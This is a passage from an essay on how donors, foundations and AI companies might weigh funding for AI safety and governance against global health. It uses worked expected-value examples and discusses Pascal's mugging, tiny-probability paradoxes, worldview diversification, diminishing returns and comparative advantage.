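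They also don't show that a donor should prefer AI safety to malaria nets. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save about 340 Americans in expectation, worth $3.4 billion at $10 million each. The same cut would save 8,200 people worldwide. If a donor can save a life with nets for $5,000, saving that many people would cost $41 million, and the donor should pay no more than that for the cut in risk. Jones's argument is much stronger for the US government, which already spends millions of dollars per life saved on safer roads and cleaner air.

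In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley make the case for government spending in the same way. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more work on preventing catastrophes, even without counting future generations. A policy that did count them would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now, and a democratic government couldn't adopt it.

### Whether tiny probabilities should count

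The governance grant has about a one in 100,000 chance of preventing human extinction. The health grant will almost certainly save thousands of children. Many people think it would be wrong to let those children die for the sake of a probability that nobody can check.

Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger promises you an astronomical reward tomorrow if you hand over your wallet today. However little you believe him, he can name a reward large enough to make the expected value of paying positive. Paying would be absurd, so something must be wrong with relying on expected value when the odds are tiny and the stakes enormous.

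Thornley (2026) points out in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that the Pascal's mugging objection is about the chance that a particular action prevents an AI catastrophe. People who work on AI safety often reply that the chance of a catastrophe isn't tiny, but this doesn't answer the objection. If extinction were 50% likely and a grant had a one in a quintillion chance of preventing it, the grant would still be a poor bet.

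Wiblin (2012) gives a better reply in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*. A single voter or campaigner is very unlikely to decide an election, but people don't usually conclude that voting is irrational. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* extends the comparison to petitions, protests and the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. In each case many people make small contributions to something that matters, and it would be strange if all of them were foolish while the effort as a whole was sensible.

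This shows that small probabilities can be worth acting on, but it helps less with estimating them. Past elections show how often the result is close, and astronomers can count asteroids, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes that shows whether a $100 million campaign has a one in 100,000 or a one in ten million chance of preventing one. At one in ten million, the campaign would save only 820 people in expectation.

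Estimates like this also tend to be too high. As with the top-ranked health projects, some of the apparent advantage probably comes from error, and *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* adds that speculative options leave more room for it. If eight out of ten governance grants that look as good as the one in the example turn out to achieve nothing, the average benefit falls from 82,000 lives to 16,400, and health ranks first. The paper still rightly rejects the idea that this discredits all work on existential risk, because the work can have value even after its estimated benefit is reduced.

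A donor could simply ignore all probabilities below some limit, but that rule has costs of its own. Beckstead and Thomas (2021), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, prove that every theory of how to value gambles must do at least one of three unattractive things:

- It gives up a certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormous.
- It sometimes passes up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
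- It denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

To see why, suppose a donor can save 20,000 people for certain. She would probably swap this for a 90% chance of saving 40,000, and swap that for an 81% chance of saving 80,000. Each trade looks good by itself, but after 110 of them her chance of saving anybody is below one in 100,000. To stop, she has to refuse a trade that doubles the number of people she could save but makes success modestly less likely.

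If only living people count, however, the chain of trades stops early. After 18 trades, the prize is more than five billion lives and the chance of winning is still 15%. The next doubling would exceed the world's population. The same limit means that no grant with less than a one in 410,000 chance of preventing extinction could match the health grant. The paradox is much harder to avoid for someone who counts all future people, because the prize has no obvious limit.

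### Ways to decide anyway

A funder can act without settling these questions by dividing its money among moral views. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes how the funder does this with four broad outlooks, which emphasise present health and wellbeing, global catastrophes, scientific progress, and animals. It argues that there may be no common scale for comparing them, so the funder divides money according to how credible it finds each outlook overall. In 2026 Coefficient Giving was expanding both its work on AI and biosecurity and its giving to global health.

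Coefficient Giving also presents the case against dividing the money. An investor diversifies to avoid ruin, but a donor who backs a failure hasn't gone bankrupt in the same sense, so they can bet on whatever has the highest expected value. If one moral view were clearly right, dividing the money would waste some of it.

But even a donor with a single moral view may want to split a large sum, because the best opportunities run out. Suppose the first $20 million of an alignment grant saves 28,000 people in expectation, and each further $20 million saves half as many as the one before. The whole $100 million then saves about 54,000. Each $20 million spent on health saves 4,000, which is more than the fourth or fifth instalment for alignment would save. Giving $60 million to alignment research and $40 million to health is best, and saves 57,000. The gain is modest, and it depends on knowing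 roughly where returns start to fall.

A donor can also pay for information before committing the rest of her money. Take the donor who thinks a governance plan has a 20% chance of saving 82,000 people in expectation and an 80% chance of being useless. If she has to choose now, she should choose health. But suppose a $5 million study could show whether the plan is good. If it is, the remaining $95 million saves about 78,000 people. If it isn't, she spends the money on health and saves 19,000. On average she saves nearly 31,000, compared with 20,000 without the study.

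No real study is that reliable, and none could measure a change in the risk of extinction. But a study could show whether legislators would support the bill, or whether a training method still works on a larger model. Information is worth paying for only if it could change the decision and arrives while the decision still matters.

Donors and workers who share goals can also divide the work by *comparative advantage*, with each doing what they are best at relative to the others. Suppose Ana would do 10 units of good a year in alignment research or 6 in health software, while Ben would do 2 in alignment or 5 in health. Ana is better at both, but together they achieve 15 units if she works on alignment and Ben on health, compared with 8 if they swap. 80,000 Hours recommends that a large group first ask how its members should be spread across problems, then where each person fits best.

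### A foundation, an AI company and an individual

A foundation with billions to give has the strongest reasons to split its money, because returns will fall as it gives more to any small field, and it can afford to learn about several at once. It could put most of its health money into proven programmes, pay for trials of the most promising medical AI tools, and release larger grants for alignment or governance in stages. Its comparative advantage is in work that companies won't pay for or can't do credibly, such as independent tests of their models.

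An AI company has different advantages, which outsiders can't easily buy. It can study unreleased models, assign computing power to safety research, and delay a product that seems dangerous. But its conflict of interest makes it a poor funder of governance research. If it wants to help patients, it may do better to offer its models cheaply than to run clinics.

*AI Benefits Post 4* recommends that large AI companies start with a portfolio even if they don't mind risk, because they need to try many kinds of benefit to learn which work. When the total is fairly small, the post favours goods that people everywhere can use, such as the knowledge of how to make a new vaccine. $100 million shared equally among everyone alive would come to just over one cent each.

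An individual giving $5,000 has little reason to divide it. The gift is too small to exhaust the good opportunities in any of the three fields, and Coefficient Giving thinks it can make sense for smaller donors to concentrate on one area. If she trusts measured results more, she can fund malaria nets and expect to save about one life. If she finds the case for safety work more convincing, she should look for a project that has someone capable of running it but lacks money.

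Her career needs a separate comparison because people's effectiveness in a field varies much more than a dollar's. 80,000 Hours allows up to four points for personal fit, a factor of 100. In the example, governance did about four times as much good as health per dollar. If the same ratio held for careers, someone who would be five times as effective in health as in governance should choose health. She may not know how good she would be at either, but she would learn more from a few months in each than from another month of adjusting the probabilities.
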